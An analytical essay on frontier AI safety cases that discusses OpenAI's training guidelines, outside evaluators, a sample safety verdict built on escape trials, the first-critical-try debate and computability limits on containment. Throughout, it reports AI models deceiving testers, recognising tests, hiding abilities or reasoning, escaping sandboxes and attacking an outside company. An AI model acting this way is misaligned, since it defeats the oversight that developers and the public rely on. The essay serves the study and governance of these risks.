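OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, but OpenAI describes those as an "aspirational north star". It accepts that matching the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

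The technical guidelines cover how developers train, contain and monitor a model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of them:

- Developers should check the training data and penalise models that cheat on tasks.
- They should track whether a model recognises tests, and block further progress above a set threshold.
- Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide it.
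- Earlier versions of the model should try to break out of the containment, so that engineers can close the gaps.
- Records of what agents do should go into storage that nobody can alter afterwards.

Under the operational guidelines, the reviewers would include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto a run, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The executives in charge would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a personal reason to care about it. It would be better, though, if some of the vetoes belonged to people outside the company that wants the model.

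OpenAI's guidelines also include checking whether the documents cover all the remaining risks. Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, worries about relying on a list for this. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed all of them, but would not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

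The guidelines covered only training by reinforcement learning, not what happens once people use the model. OpenAI had gone further by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the work of one of them, Apollo Research, which will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether:

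- training rewarded models for undermining their developers
- models do so under strong testing
- models have tried to do so during internal use
- their reasoning would give them away

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Zvi welcomes the project but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Even so, four precise claims that an outsider can show to be false are much more useful to a scientific panel than a general assurance.

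### A specimen verdict

Here is what a short verdict could look like for an imaginary system, M, that is well below superintelligence. The numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Finding | If the operator keeps to these conditions, the chance that M gains access to a computer outside its approved network is at most 1% over the life of this verdict. The assessors have at least 90% confidence in that limit. |
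| System | The registered copy of M. Further training makes it a different system. |
| Use | Up to 10,000 programming tasks for one company, with no internet access and no work on training other AI systems. |
| Safeguards | A separate monitor checks every action. Two people outside the project can each stop M. M stops automatically if nobody acknowledges an alert within ten minutes. |
| Evidence | M made no attempt to leave the network in 30,000 independent trials that it showed no sign of recognising as tests. In 300 further trials testers ordered it to break out, and it failed every time. |
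| Exclusions | Harm from the programs M writes, theft of its parameters, and other companies' systems. |
| Expiry | After six months or 10,000 tasks, whichever comes first. |
| Withdrawal | M attempts to leave the network, even unsuccessfully. The operator breaks a condition. M performs above the tested level. Someone finds a flaw that these trials would have missed. |

The 1% figure comes from the 3/n rule. With 30,000 clean trials, the upper limit on M's rate of attempts is 0.01% per task, and with 300 failed breakouts, the upper limit on its success rate is 1% per attempt. Multiplying the two gives one in a million per task, or 1% for 10,000 tasks. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Without the breakout trials, the upper limit would reach 1% after only 100 tasks.

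The six-month expiry has a precedent. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under European rules to reconsider the safety reports for its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise a report if further training changes what a model can do or a new connection to other software increases the risk.

The verdict still depends partly on judgement, because the assessors have to assume that M tries as hard to escape when testers order it to as it would for its own reasons, and that the trials resemble the real tasks. But anyone who disagrees can point to the assumption they dispute, and the verdict lapses if the operator changes the system.

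A panel could not simply replace M with a superintelligent system. The evidence in the table comes from 300 trials in which testers ordered M to break out, knowing that a breakout would be embarrassing but recoverable. If the system could overpower them, a single breakout could be the catastrophe they were trying to rule out.

### The first system able to overpower its makers

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute that produced the draft treaty, make this problem central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a developer will at some point build the first AI system that could overpower humanity if it tried, and that everything the developer knows will come from systems that couldn't. In their view, this is the difference that matters most, and people won't get a second attempt if the safeguards don't work on the new system.

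Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligent AI to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Even experienced teams have lost probes to faults that appeared only in flight. Scher and colleagues similarly expect much harder alignment problems to appear only once AI is so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure.

Testers can stage an opportunity for an AI system to seize power, but they can't be sure it would behave the same way with a real one. A weaker system may behave well because it couldn't succeed anyway, and a stronger one may recognise the test. To be sure, testers would have to give the system a real chance to take over.

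Gradualists doubt that there will be a single point at which a system becomes able to overpower everyone. What a system can do depends on its access to money, computers and people, and on the defences it meets, including other AI systems. On this view, AI systems would cause many smaller failures first, and people would learn from them. Gradualists have in mind cases like the long-horizon model that failed in unexpected ways in July 2026. Another is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release in September after internal tests showed it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions.

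Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest defence of the gradualist view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it and are slow to trust it with anything important. They distinguish intelligence from power and argue that people can deny AI systems power by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They think an AI that pursued its instructions to a catastrophic extreme would already have made the same kind of mistake in less important work, so people would not have given it more important work.

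This is a good argument about careless systems, which make mistakes wherever they work. It is weaker for a system that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending, because that system would pass every trial before it got an important job. The argument also relies on the caution of customers, who have no say over what happens inside a laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from inside OpenAI's testing environment. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely only on sandboxes, the closed environments where it runs models, to contain highly capable ones.

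Yudkowsky and Soares's argument does not show that all earlier evidence is worthless. Nobody can directly test the first system able to overpower its makers, but scientists also accept indirect tests of climate models and nuclear repositories. The dispute is about how well evidence from weaker systems applies to the first such system, and researchers could learn something about that.

Gradualists would gain support if the rates of small failures changed smoothly from one generation of AI to the next, if researchers could predict those rates, and if milder versions always came before serious failures. Their case would be much stronger if detectors that read a model's internal activity kept working as models became more capable.

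Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if models misbehaved more as their chances of succeeding at it improved. Researchers could test for this by giving successive models staged opportunities to misbehave that differ only in how likely the misbehaviour is to succeed. Other supporting evidence would be models deliberately hiding abilities in tests, serious failures with no milder versions beforehand, and growing differences between how models act when they suspect a test and when they don't.

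The two lists are not equally decisive. A sudden change in behaviour at some level of capability would show that such changes are possible. Ten generations of AI systems without a sudden change would make one less likely in the eleventh, but could not rule it out, particularly if the eleventh were the first with a realistic chance of taking over.

### What computability theory rules out

Some computer scientists have argued that no amount of evidence could help, because containing a superintelligence is mathematically impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) begins with Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input or run forever.

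Suppose someone had a perfect harm-checker, which could read any program and its input and correctly report whether running it would harm people. Take any program T and build a new one with two steps:

1. Run T in isolation until it stops.
2. Then do something harmful.

The new program harms people only if T stops, so the checker's report on whether the program is harmful would also show whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so the perfect harm-checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligent system could run any program, and conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that would stop it whenever it was going to do harm and let it run otherwise.

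The proof is sound, but it rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker can give the correct answer for every possible program. A regulator only has to judge one system, and can refuse permission whenever the answer is unclear. The theorem allows a checker that approves a program only after finding a proof of its safety and rejects everything else. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one, as long as its definition of harm and its model of the world were right.

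Alfonseca and colleagues themselves discuss a problem that is impossible to solve in general but has been solved for a restricted class of programs. A "busy beaver" is the very simple program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No program can identify the busy beavers of every size. In 2016 mathematicians had not settled the case of programs with five internal states, because they could not prove that about 40 of them ran forever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof.

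Alfonseca and colleagues reply that proofs of this kind work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that a superintelligent system would need a general programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input, and that restricting it enough to verify it would remove most of its value. They may well be right, but this is an engineering judgement that the theorem does not prove.

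Engineers might also restrict the system's surroundings instead of the system itself. They could build a simple gate that lets through one yes-or-no answer a day, and prove that the gate works whatever is behind it. They would still have to worry about what people did with the answer. The theorem also concerns certainty, whereas the safety condition requires only a probability below p. No general method can determine whether every program will crash either, yet regulators certify particular aircraft control systems.

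### If nobody could meet the standard

An AI developer might object that a safety verdict of this kind is impossible to reach. A critic could always think of another scenario to examine, and if the first-test argument is right, the decisive experiment can never take place. Requiring developers to wait "until" scientists agree would then amount to a permanent ban.

Supporters of the prohibition can answer that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, who chooses the design and the safeguards and holds most of the information about both. Everyone else shares the risk without having chosen it. If critics had the burden, they would have to prove the danger of a system they couldn't inspect and that might not exist yet. Bengio and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should take particular care when a possible harm is very severe and its likelihood is unknown.

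Some AI developers already accept part of this burden. OpenAI has proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company has also written that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without people, "unless and until it can be done safely". A company that sets this condition can hardly object in principle to having to show that it has been met.

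But deciding who must provide the evidence doesn't settle how much is enough. Delay has drawbacks too, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would forgo some beneficial uses of AI. If a panel refused all indirect evidence, or responded to every safety case by demanding one more scenario, no developer could meet its standard. To be fair to the developer, before the panel sees a particular system it should publish the permitted probability and the kinds of evidence it would accept.

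It could also test the standard on something harmless, such as a chess program that runs on a disconnected computer and can only display moves. If the program fails, the standard is too strict. If it passes and every proposed superintelligent system fails, the more likely explanation is that nobody yet knows how to build one safely. The signatories want the prohibition to remain in that case.
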